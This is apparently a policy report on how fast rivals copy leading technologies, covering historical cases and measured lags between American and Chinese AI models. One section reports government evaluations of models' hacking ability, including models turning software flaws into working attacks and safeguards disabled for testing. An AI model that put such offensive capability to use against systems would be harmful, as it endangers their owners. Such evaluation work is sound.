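Some evidence suggests that the gap in use between rich and developing countries has begun to close for digital technologies. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo added six newer technologies to the data, including three generations of mobile networks. 4G took two years on average to arrive, and developing countries scored 135 percent of the rich countries' level. However, the measure for mobile networks is the number of people living within reach of a signal, which is a poor guide to how they use it. In the same study, developing countries' intensity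 of internet use was still only about 44 percent of the rich countries' level.

These figures are averages over many countries, most of them poor, and they count from the date of invention rather than from when a competitor first had a working product. They therefore don't measure how long one rival takes to copy another. Most countries also got their tractors and telephones by buying them, which doesn't require the ability to make them. The shortest lags in the table, 11 years for personal computers and 3 for the internet, are a better guide to what a rich or technically advanced rival can do.

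Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries rank in much the same order in their use of different technologies. They also found that countries' levels of use of a typical technology converged by about 4 percent a year, which would halve a gap in 17 years. Convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones. In an earlier paper, Comin and Hobijn found that the speed of adoption depended most on education, the type of government, openness to trade, and whether a country already had the technology's predecessors. A state that already runs large data centres and trains many programmers should therefore adopt AI quickly, whoever invents the next model.

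### Stolen designs and the capacity to build

The Soviet atomic bomb project gives some indication of how much a determined rival gains from having the leader's knowledge, which averages over many countries can't show. It is closer to an experiment because Soviet intelligence obtained the American design.

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had already passed a detailed description of the plutonium bomb to Soviet agents. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was close to a copy of it. It took four years from the start of Stalin's crash programme. The American bomb took about three years from the time the army took charge in 1942. The Americans had no earlier bomb to copy, but they had a much richer economy and no war damage.

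Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years in building an atomic bomb, so perfect American secrecy would have lengthened its lag from four years to five or six. Most of the lag came from the need to mine uranium, which espionage could not supply, and to build reactors and a plant to extract plutonium. David Holloway's history of the programme, *Stalin and the Bomb*, treats the shortage of uranium as a main constraint. Soviet physicists also repeated many of the American calculations and experiments, partly because they could not be sure that the stolen material was genuine.

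Some of the missing capacity was tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people acquire by practice and can't fully write down. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi published a study of tacit knowledge in nuclear weapons design. The American designers they interviewed described their work as a matter of judgement, learned over years from older colleagues. MacKenzie and Spinardi also observed that later nuclear programmes had generally taken at least as long as the first, although their scientists knew that a bomb was possible and roughly how it worked. Britain needed more than five years, from its decision in January 1947 to its first test in October 1952, even though British scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

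MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons if a generation of designers retired without successors. The slow British and Soviet programmes are weaker evidence for this than the interviews, since both countries also had less money and less plutonium than the United States. But tacit knowledge still explains why a state would want the scientists as well as the documents.

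Soviet computing is a closer parallel to AI because it involved copying software as well as machines. IBM announced its System/360 family of computers in 1964. At the end of the 1960s, the Soviet Union and its East European allies abandoned several of their own designs and decided to build computers compatible with IBM's. IBM's manuals described how the machines behaved, and the bloc countries obtained some of the machines to study. Compatibility was attractive largely because the new computers could run programs that IBM and its customers had already written.

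The standard Soviet operating systems for these machines were adaptations of IBM's, but the hardware was harder to copy. The first Soviet-bloc models went into production around 1972, roughly eight years after IBM announced the System/360. IBM announced its next line, the System/370, in 1970, and the Soviet equivalent came in the late 1970s, so the lag had hardly changed. Soviet factories struggled to make reliable chips and disk drives in large numbers, and having the manuals did not help much with that.

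By the time an imitator has copied the current product, a newer one has replaced it. Soviet planners avoided the cost and risk of designing their own line of computers, but they committed themselves to staying eight years behind IBM. Arguably they also let their own designers' skills decline, which is the danger Bostrom meant when he wrote about absorptive capacity.

### Why advanced weapons became harder to copy

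Before the First World War, followers often caught up quickly. Britain commissioned the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany had its first comparable ship three years later. In 1905 the Japanese navy relied mostly on warships built in Britain, but by 1913 Japan had commissioned two battleships faster and larger than their British counterparts.

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that weapons have become too complex to copy as easily as they once were. They say imitation has an advantage over invention only if the imitator can easily acquire the industry needed to use a foreign design and the inventor's know-how can reach the imitator, and that growing complexity has undermined both conditions. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines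 of code, and the F-35 of 2015 on 5.6 million. Every added part can interfere with the others, so the number of possible faults rises much faster than the number of parts.

They also ask why, if imitation is easy, states spend any money on military innovation instead of waiting to copy it.

In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, an interview with Gady (2019), the Gillis explained that stolen blueprints may be out of date and may not describe how to produce a material or fit the parts together. Impurities in a turbine blade, or slightly wrong cooling holes, can destroy an engine. China had worked on fighter engines since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on them in the decade before 2019, but Mauro Gilli said its most advanced engines were still exploding in ground tests that year.

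Stealth aircraft are their main example. The basic theory was never secret. A Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, published it in 1962, and American engineers used a translation. Serbian forces shot down an American F-117 stealth aircraft in 1999, and Russia and China were able to examine the wreck. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) adds that China lagged in engines and aerospace software as well as in stealth, and that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter.

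The American lead in stealth aircraft lasted 34 years or less than 12, depending on which aircraft one compares. Asia Times' *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat* (2025) puts it at more than four decades, but the aircraft it compares, the F-117 and China's J-20, entered service 34 years apart, in 1983 and 2017. The J-20 is also a fighter of a later generation, and its American counterpart, the F-22, entered service at the end of 2005, less than 12 years before it. By 2025 China had perhaps 300 J-20s, more than the number of F-22s the United States ever built. The J-20 may be a poor copy, since nobody outside the two air forces knows how well it evades radar, but the lead looks much smaller than it did when Gilli and Gilli wrote.

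Even a perfect copy of American stealth technology might not give China the advantage the United States got from it. According to a US Air Force analysis reported in Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026), Chinese planners credit American success to the technology itself, when it came from using stealth as one part of a broader approach to air combat. The Air Force has an interest in believing this, but the claim fits what Comin and Mestieri found for civilian technologies.

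Extreme ultraviolet lithography shows the same pattern in a commercial industry, chipmaking. Japanese researchers demonstrated the principle in the 1980s. The Dutch company ASML shipped its first experimental machines in 2006, and chipmakers began large-scale production with its machines around 2019. Nikon and Canon, which once dominated lithography, dropped out, and ASML became the only supplier. Its machines depend on mirrors and lasers that took specialist suppliers decades to develop.

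That lead may not be permanent either. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype that could generate the required light but had not yet produced working chips. People close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for working chips. If they are right, China will reach that point about 11 years after mass production first began. The engineers seem to have brought the know-how with them, as MacKenzie and Spinardi would have expected.

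Arbel and Tokson think AI differs only partly from these industries. Before OpenAI released o1, they write, much of the American lead rested on chips, data and capital. The release revealed a better method and shifted competition towards algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could innovate for themselves. On this view, an advantage in a single technology can change from one that is hard to copy, as in lithography, to one that is easy to copy, like a published theorem.

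Gilli and Gilli's argument failed conspicuously in one case, that of drones. Mauro Gilli told Gady in 2019 that earlier expectations of imminent drone wars now looked "surreal", because reliable drones were hard to build and easy to counter. Russia and Ukraine have since fought a war in which both sides use drones on an enormous scale, many of them cheap and assembled from commercial parts. The complex military drones Gilli had in mind are hard to copy, but armies could do a great deal with simple ones. A follower in AI might likewise get much of the benefit from a cruder system than the leader's.

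### A program that leaked

Technology that is almost entirely software can spread within weeks. The US National Security Agency reportedly spent more than five years using EternalBlue, a program that broke into computers through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it online. The next month, attackers whom the US government later identified as North Korean used it in WannaCry, which locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In June, Russian military intelligence used it in NotPetya, an attack that did billions of dollars of damage.

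The new owners needed no factories and little special skill, because the program ran on ordinary computers. Easy copying ended the agency's exclusive use suddenly, but the agency had kept that exclusive use for five years simply by keeping the file secret.

Using the program also put it at risk of being copied. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had been using related tools from the same agency at least a year before the leak. Symantec thought the group had probably reconstructed them after seeing them in an attack. Distillation poses a similar risk to AI developers, because a rival can learn from a model's outputs.

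A leaked AI model would spread like any other file, but a large one needs far more computing power to run than EternalBlue did, so it falls somewhere between that stolen program and the stolen bomb design.

### Inventing first or spreading widely

If how widely a technology is used matters more than when it arrives, the country that invents it may not gain the most from it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding builds a theory of great powers on this idea in a 2024 book. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contains reviews of the book and Ding's reply.

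The theory is about general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which improve for a long time and come to be used in most industries. Ding argues that a country rises by spreading such a technology through its whole economy faster than its rivals do. The competing view, which he calls the leading-sector approach, is that a country rises by dominating the newest industry.

In the late nineteenth century Germany had the most celebrated chemical industry, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across its manufacturing. A century later Japan led in consumer electronics, but computers spread more widely through the American economy and raised its productivity in the 1990s. Ding thinks such differences come mainly from the supply of ordinary engineers who can adapt a new technology to each trade. Britain trained them through night lectures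 at mechanics' institutes during the first industrial revolution, and the United States later trained them through computer science degrees.

For racing, this makes the date of invention matter less and the speed of adoption matter more. Suppose country A has a new kind of AI a year before country B, but A takes 30 years to spread it through its economy at a steady pace and B takes 20. B overtakes A three years after A's invention, when each uses the technology in a tenth of its economy. If B took six years to copy the technology instead of one, it would overtake A 18 years after A's invention. The faster rivals can copy, the more the outcome depends on who uses the technology best, and the less a country gains from rushing to develop it first.

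States still compete to adopt AI, though, and one that fears falling behind may push it into hospitals, factories and ministries before anyone has tested it properly. Ding would rather see governments invest in training. He thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread AI, but that American policymakers focus too much on stopping inventions from leaking. As a result, he believes, they shut out Chinese students who would have added to the country's supply of AI engineers.

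The reviewers mostly accept that use matters but doubt how much the theory can predict. Daniel Drezner points out that people can reliably recognise a general-purpose technology only in hindsight, and that its economic benefits take decades to appear. Ding replies that researchers can spot likely candidates early, for instance by counting how many patent fields mention a technology.

David Kang offers another explanation for Japan's failure to overtake the United States. He argues that Japan had far fewer people and then declined to reform its economy, and that China's population gives it a much better chance. Ding answers that Japan was a serious challenger, since its income per person peaked at about 85 percent of the American level and its total economy reached 71 percent. China's economy is now around 65 percent the size of America's.

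Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise the possibility that early monopolies help countries spread a technology later, which would restore some value to being first. They think Japan's experience counts against this, since Japan dominated several new industries and computing still spread slowly there. Their reading is fair, but Japan is only one case. Ding also tests the theory statistically on a wider set of countries, but only a few great powers have risen or fallen in an industrial revolution, and historians can explain each rise or fall in several ways.

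His theory is also about productivity. It implies that a state has little reason to race if the goal is economic growth. It applies less to a technology that would be decisive even if only one laboratory or army had it and it never spread through the economy. The atomic bomb was such a technology, and people who expect AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage think of AI in the same way.

### How well the history fits AI

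The statistical studies leave out the technologies that would best support the case for racing. Comin and Mestieri kept 25 of the 104 technologies in a database, choosing those with good records from early in their spread in both rich and poor countries. This excluded any technology that its owner managed to withhold from everyone else. Case studies have the opposite bias. Writers choose stealth and lithography because those leads lasted, and seldom write about the many military secrets that rivals matched within a year or two.

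The measured lag also depends on the starting date. Fink and colleagues date the electric car from a General Motors prototype of 1973 and find an average lag of 37 years. Electric cars were on the road before 1900, so counting from then would have given a lag of more than a century. Researchers could date AI from the 1950s, from the transformer in 2017 or from the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, and their choice would change how quickly AI appears to have spread.

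AI might also speed up its own spread more than any earlier technology could. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is unique in this respect, because it replaces workers and can replicate itself, but they leave the question open. In Ding's account, the scarce resource is engineers who can fit a general technology to particular jobs. An AI that can do this engineering would supply some of the skilled labor needed for its own spread.

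Tacit knowledge may also become easier to copy. At Los Alamos, it was held by people, who could not be duplicated. If an AI model learns how to train other models or diagnose a failing engine, part of that skill is stored in its weights, and anyone who steals the weights gets it. Followers would then avoid one of the obstacles that slowed the British and Soviet bomb programmes, though they would still have to build data centres, as those programmes had to build reactors.

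Faster adoption could favour either the leader or its followers. If the best AI is also the best at helping firms adopt AI, the leader will spread it faster at home than a follower can with last year's model, and a country's advantage in using AI will come to depend on how capable its models are. If last year's model is good enough for most of that work, a country that is a year behind will lose little. We can't tell from earlier technologies which will happen, and much depends on how far behind the followers are.

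## Measurements: how fast leading AI models are matched

In AI, the followers are currently somewhere between three and ten months behind the leaders. The range is wide because researchers compare different groups of models, use different tests, and disagree about when one model has matched another.

Most of these measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. Most of the best open-weight models are now Chinese and most of the best closed ones are American, so the comparison is also a rough guide to the gap between the two countries.

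### Four months, or six

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on this index. Between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best closed model. Epoch measured this lag for each day by taking the best open-weight model then available and finding the last date on which no closed model was clearly better.

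This test favors the followers. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch re-estimates them many times from resampled data, and it counts an open-weight model as matching a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of the estimates. If the open-weight model's best estimate must be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rises to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

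Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. The lag grows each day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, then drops suddenly, so an average over several months is more informative than a single comparison.

Epoch AI also found that American developers have produced every record-setting model on the index since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. This average is longer partly because it includes a period when Chinese developers were much further behind and the best open-weight models came from Meta.

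### Public tests and private ones

The lag is much longer on tests whose questions developers can't see. In a 2026 comparison, open-weight models were four to six months behind closed ones on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones. The comparison measured the lag at a series of score thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, by counting the months between the first closed model to cross each threshold and the first open-weight model to do so.

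The most likely explanation is that developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily to the public tests. Published questions end up in training data, and a developer can keep adjusting a model until its score rises. Epoch says its own figure may be too low for the same reason.

Some of the difference may come from the private tests themselves. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes work slightly worse than the originals. OpenAI also had access to some of the material in one private mathematics benchmark, which could have raised its scores. Both problems would make the gap on private tests look longer than it is. But real work is more varied than any benchmark, and the big closed developers learn from more business customers, so followers could be even further behind in practice.

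In the worked example from economic theory, lengthening the lag from four months to ten lowers the lasting edge needed to justify racing from 1.10 to 0.87 a year. That is a fairly small change given how large the disagreement about the evidence is.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue against measuring several years of progress with one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects what people were trying to do when they wrote it. They say that DeepSeek's R1 reached impressive scores in January 2025 but did almost no economically valuable work, whereas two Chinese models from the summer of 2026, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. If so, followers have become better at matching what customers pay for, regardless of whether the lag in test scores has changed.

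### Hacking, and the case of Kimi K3

Governments have measured the lag most carefully in cyber capability, the ability to break into computer systems. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a closed model released seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the institute had found lags of six to ten months.

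Moonshot released Kimi K3 that same month. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* considers and rejects a face-value reading of the model's benchmark scores, which would put it level with American models that were one to seven weeks old.

The British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 together and found a much larger gap. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Models had to turn each flaw into a working attack, and the most serious attacks run the attacker's own code on the target. The leading models achieved this level of attack for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while K3 achieved it for none.

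In the simulated company network, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models in earlier tests had finished it six and seven times. The institutes call these results preliminary, and they tested only hacking. Still, K3 was clearly further behind on this difficult practical skill than on general tests, where it seemed a few weeks behind.

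That advantage soon shrank. In September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own. Anthropic had announced the first model with this ability, Claude Mythos Preview, five months earlier. In *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI reports that its researchers also got GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes into working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Sharing this kind of ability with Mythos Preview doesn't make GLM-5.3 its equal, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a hacking-specific version of Epoch's index.

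Outsiders had little chance to distil Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had given it only to selected defenders. But they might have been able to distil OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AISI describes as a similar leap and which was on general sale from April. Matching Mythos Preview would therefore not necessarily show that rivals can catch up without distillation.

### Is the lag growing?

The American think tank SCSP (the Special Competitive Studies Project) tracked the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Epoch's index in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out, then widened to 9 by November 2025. SCSP also reports that Kimi K3 later scored 158, compared with 163 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

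Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The gap in capability is growing again unless the best Chinese score has also risen by 11 points since K3.

The lag in months has changed less. Epoch's average lag for open-weight models was three months from January 2023 to October 2025 and four months in early 2026. The comparison on 17 benchmarks shows the lag growing since R1 on both public and private tests, but AISI found it shrinking for hacking. In the newest estimates, from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's new open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

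A gap can grow in points while staying the same in months, because leading models now improve faster.

### Proof that it works

OpenAI released an early version of o1 on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months later. OpenAI hid most of o1's reasoning from users, so rivals couldn't simply train on it. But they learned from o1 that a model does much better on hard problems if it is trained to reason at length before answering, and several of them soon built models trained this way.

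Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon ran once one had shown it was possible. R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ computing operations to train, and Epoch very roughly guesses that o1 took ten times as many. In another case, a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with little public information.

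Even a follower that learns a method immediately has to train a model with it, which might take three months, and the leader keeps working during that time. The follower also has to find out which details matter. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, so copying ideas has not removed their need to do research.

Researchers also take ideas with them when they change jobs, but they move both from leaders to followers and from followers to leaders. Some have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as the French developer Mistral, while the richest laboratories recruit from everybody else. Epoch estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. The leaders can also read whatever their followers publish. Ideas that spread in these ways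 speed up the whole field, but it is less obvious that they close the gap between leaders and followers.

Theft is the hardest route to measure, since a successful thief has every reason to keep quiet about it.

### How much does distillation explain?

Distillation is different because it mainly helps the followers. In June 2026 Anthropic added a fourth Chinese company, Alibaba, to the three it had accused in February. Across the two disclosures, SCSP counts about 49,000 fraudulent accounts and the following minimum numbers of exchanges with Claude:

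| Company | Exchanges attributed to it |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | 13 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 |

Alibaba's alleged campaign lasted 45 days and averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day. MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of its release. SCSP stresses that these are Anthropic's allegations and have not been independently verified. It also accepts that Chinese engineers have made real advances, and that benchmark scores can't distinguish these from the effects of distillation.

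Distillation needs little material. Epoch found that about 4 billion tokens (fragments of words) were enough to pass on much of R1's reasoning ability, and thinks MiniMax could have collected 100 billion from Claude. DeepSeek would have collected only about 1.2 billion if its exchanges with Claude were about as long as MiniMax's. That seems too little to explain much of DeepSeek's success, though DeepSeek may also have used other companies' models.

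DeepSeek itself distilled R1 into several smaller models, based on Alibaba's Qwen, and the results show what gets lost:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Large copy | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Small copy | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
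| Smallest copy | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The small copy scores within 5 points of R1 on the easier mathematics test but more than 20 points below it on the other two tests. The easier test alone would make the copy seem nearly as good as R1.

Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation lets a follower reach a similar level of general ability with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. Many followers need roughly a tenfold reduction. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI together.

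Anthropic gives distillation a larger role, blaming it and the evasion of American export controls for China's ability to follow so closely. It says that acting against both might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, because it sells the model in question and competes with the companies it accuses. If Anthropic is right, ending the copying would strengthen the incentive to race, as securing the weights might.

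Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open-weight models, doubts that distillation is the whole explanation. He agrees that 100 billion tokens could improve a model meaningfully. But to reason well in many settings, a model usually has to learn from its own trial and error on a large scale, and a follower has to build the practice tasks and do that training itself. Lambert discussed the question with a member of Epoch's staff in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026), and stressed how uncertain they both were about where AI was heading.

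Distillation might also explain where copies fall short. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises this possibility for K3's poor hacking results. The two institutes switched off the American models' safeguards against hacking requests for their tests, but the public versions have them, and an imitator can't learn from answers a model refuses to give. The explanation is plausible, but GLM-5.3 showed within weeks that a Chinese developer could acquire the skill somehow.

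### If the leader slowed down

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (1 December 2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer argued that what matters is how large the gap between American and Chinese models would be if American companies slowed down. People often assume instead that a leader with a four-month lead would lose it by pausing for longer than four months. The paper divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from China's own computing power, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States. The second part includes distillation, smuggled chips, bought training tasks, espionage, returning researchers, and the use of American models to help with research.

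If the leader slows down, much of the second part shrinks too. A follower can't distil a model that nobody has built.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a follower is four months behind and currently moving as fast as the leader. Some share of its speed comes from its own research, which is steady. The rest comes from the leader and shrinks in proportion to the gap. The shares below are invented.

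| Share of follower's speed that is homegrown | If the leader stops, follower draws level after | If the leader halves its speed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 months | Follower draws level after 8 months |
| 70% | 5 months | Follower draws level after 12 months |
| 40% | 6 months | Follower never draws level |
| 10% | 10 months | Follower never draws level |

The same measured lag can therefore leave a leader with a lot of room to slow down or very little. A leader can halve its speed indefinitely without losing first place, as long as the follower's own research moves at less than half the leader's original speed. Gan's model of a pause, which also assumed that copying fades as the gap closes, gave a similar result.

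In this calculation, if only 10 percent of the follower's speed comes from its own work and the leader doubles its speed, the gap in capability roughly doubles, but the lag rises only from 4 months to 4.2. If 40 percent comes from its own work, the lag rises to about 5.3 months. The leader's progress also speeds up the follower, so racing gives the leader a larger advantage in capability but very little extra time.

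This argument gives a leader less reason to fear a pause, but it has weak points. Followers could keep using existing American models for distillation and to help with their research. Smuggled chips would keep working. If only one American company slowed down, followers could learn from the others. Nobody has a good measurement of the homegrown share, and estimates of it depend on the unsettled dispute about distillation. *America First* observes that the case for global coordination depends on the fear that China would otherwise overtake the United States, so a low homegrown share would weaken that case considerably.

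### Hidden models and whole research programmes

All these measurements start when a developer releases a model or publishes enough results for others to score it. Epoch warns that leading companies don't always release their most capable models. For example, its database includes an "AI co-mathematician" that Google DeepMind described in May 2026 but did not release, and that has no score on the index.

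Suppose a company uses a model internally for three months before selling it, and a rival matches the released version four months after its release. If the rival releases its model as soon as it works, the leader had the capability to itself for seven months. For the first three, it could have used the model for research while nobody outside the company could distil it. But followers also hold models back, so the true lag exceeds the gap between releases only by the difference between the two delays.

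Matching a model is also a much smaller achievement than matching the organisation that built it. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably equal American ones during 2025. They didn't on Epoch's index, but RAND mainly argued that the United States would still have far more total computing power even if the models were equal. A follower may put most of its resources into one model that rivals the leader's best, while the leader runs more experiments, serves more customers and trains its next model.

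The difference could grow if AI takes over more of the research, because a company with more chips can run more copies of its best model as researchers. A rival whose model has the same score may be able to run only a tenth as many. In April 2026 Epoch thought the leaders' use of their own models had sped up their work noticeably, but not yet enough to change the competition.

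## Physical inputs: the chips and energy that each copy needs

A rival that obtains a leading model's weights still has to run them on something. The number of copies it can run at once is

*N* = *C* / *c*,

where *C* is its inference compute (the capacity it has for running models) and *c* is the amount each copy needs. Duplicating the file changes neither number. A follower with a perfect copy of the leader's model and a tenth of its chips gets a tenth as many AI workers.

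*Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project forecasters behind AI 2027, uses this point to explain why China never fully closes the gap in their scenario, even though it steals American weights and research secrets.

### Running Kimi K3

Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K3 gives an idea of how large *c* is. Its official description, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. A chip can process them quickly only if they are in its own fast memory. At one byte each, they would take up 2,800 gigabytes, so storing them would require 20 chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, or 15 chips with 192.

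Moonshot released most of the parameters at about half a byte each, so the weights take up a little over 1,500 gigabytes. They fit on 11 or 12 of the smaller chips, or 8 or 9 of the larger ones. NVIDIA tested the model on eight of its GB300 chips, which have 288 gigabytes of memory each.

That is the minimum for loading the model. Each conversation needs more memory to hold its text so far, and according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*, Moonshot recommends linking 64 or more chips. But one loaded set of weights can handle many conversations at once, so it makes more sense to count workers (separate streams of work) than files.

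K3 uses 104 billion of its parameters for each token it produces, which takes about 208 billion operations at two operations per parameter. Nvidia's H100, which analysts use as a unit of computing power, can do at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the relevant precision. Chips that generate text are idle much of the time while data arrives from memory, so this estimate assumes they reach 5 percent of that speed. Each H100 in a large cluster then produces about 480 tokens a second. If a worker needs 50 tokens a second, each H100 supports about 10 workers. The true number could easily be several times higher or lower, depending on how much each worker has to read and how well the engineers have tuned the system.

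At that rate, a million workers need 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the data centre Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of 700,000 H100s, draws 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion. The million workers would need a seventh of that, or about $5 billion of equipment and buildings and 160 megawatts of power. That is about $5,000 per worker, which is cheap compared with a salary, but a country that wants tens of millions of workers has to find hundreds of billions of dollars and the chips, which are harder to get.

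Renting is also possible. Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens of output, so a worker writing 50 tokens a second all year would cost about $24,000, plus a charge for what it reads. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire points out that K3 is free to download but not particularly cheap to run. It is too big for a laptop or desktop and needs specialised chips, almost all of them from American firms. McGuire also reports that the White House said Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. If so, Moonshot needed hardware it couldn't copy even to catch up.

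### Who has the chips

The United States has received 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10 percent, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share is rising. It was 78 percent of the computing power added worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same data (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China has about 18 percent of the chips by number, but many are weaker models.

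Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Applying Epoch's country shares to that total gives about 12.3 million for the United States and 1.7 million for China. Smuggling makes China's figure less certain than the American one. Epoch thinks smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate is 660,000, or roughly a third of everything China had, which implies a Chinese total of about 2 million. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, which would be about a million H100-equivalents or somewhat more.

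Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives similar estimates for the leading companies at the end of 2025. OpenAI used about half of its computing power that year to run models and the rest for research and training. The last column of the table assumes that every company uses half of its computing power to run K3.

| Holder | H100-equivalents | K3 workers it could run |
|---|---|---|
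| United States | 12.3 million | 62 million |
| China | 2 million | 10 million |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 8.7 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 7.9 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 6 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1 million | 5 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 3.1 million |

With identical software, the United States could run about six times as many AI workers as China. This ratio doesn't depend on the number of workers per chip, which is a rough guess. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in computing at about nine to one.

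Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while American companies keep theirs separate. According to the figures in the table, one Chinese project with all of the country's chips would have had slightly more computing power than OpenAI. But it would have to take chips from every other Chinese user and link many different types across many sites. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

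Spending plans suggest a larger gap between the US and China. Brookings reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in one year, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest $53 billion over three years.

### Memory

China could escape this disadvantage by making its own chips, and Huawei is trying. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also weaker, so its output would equal 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million.

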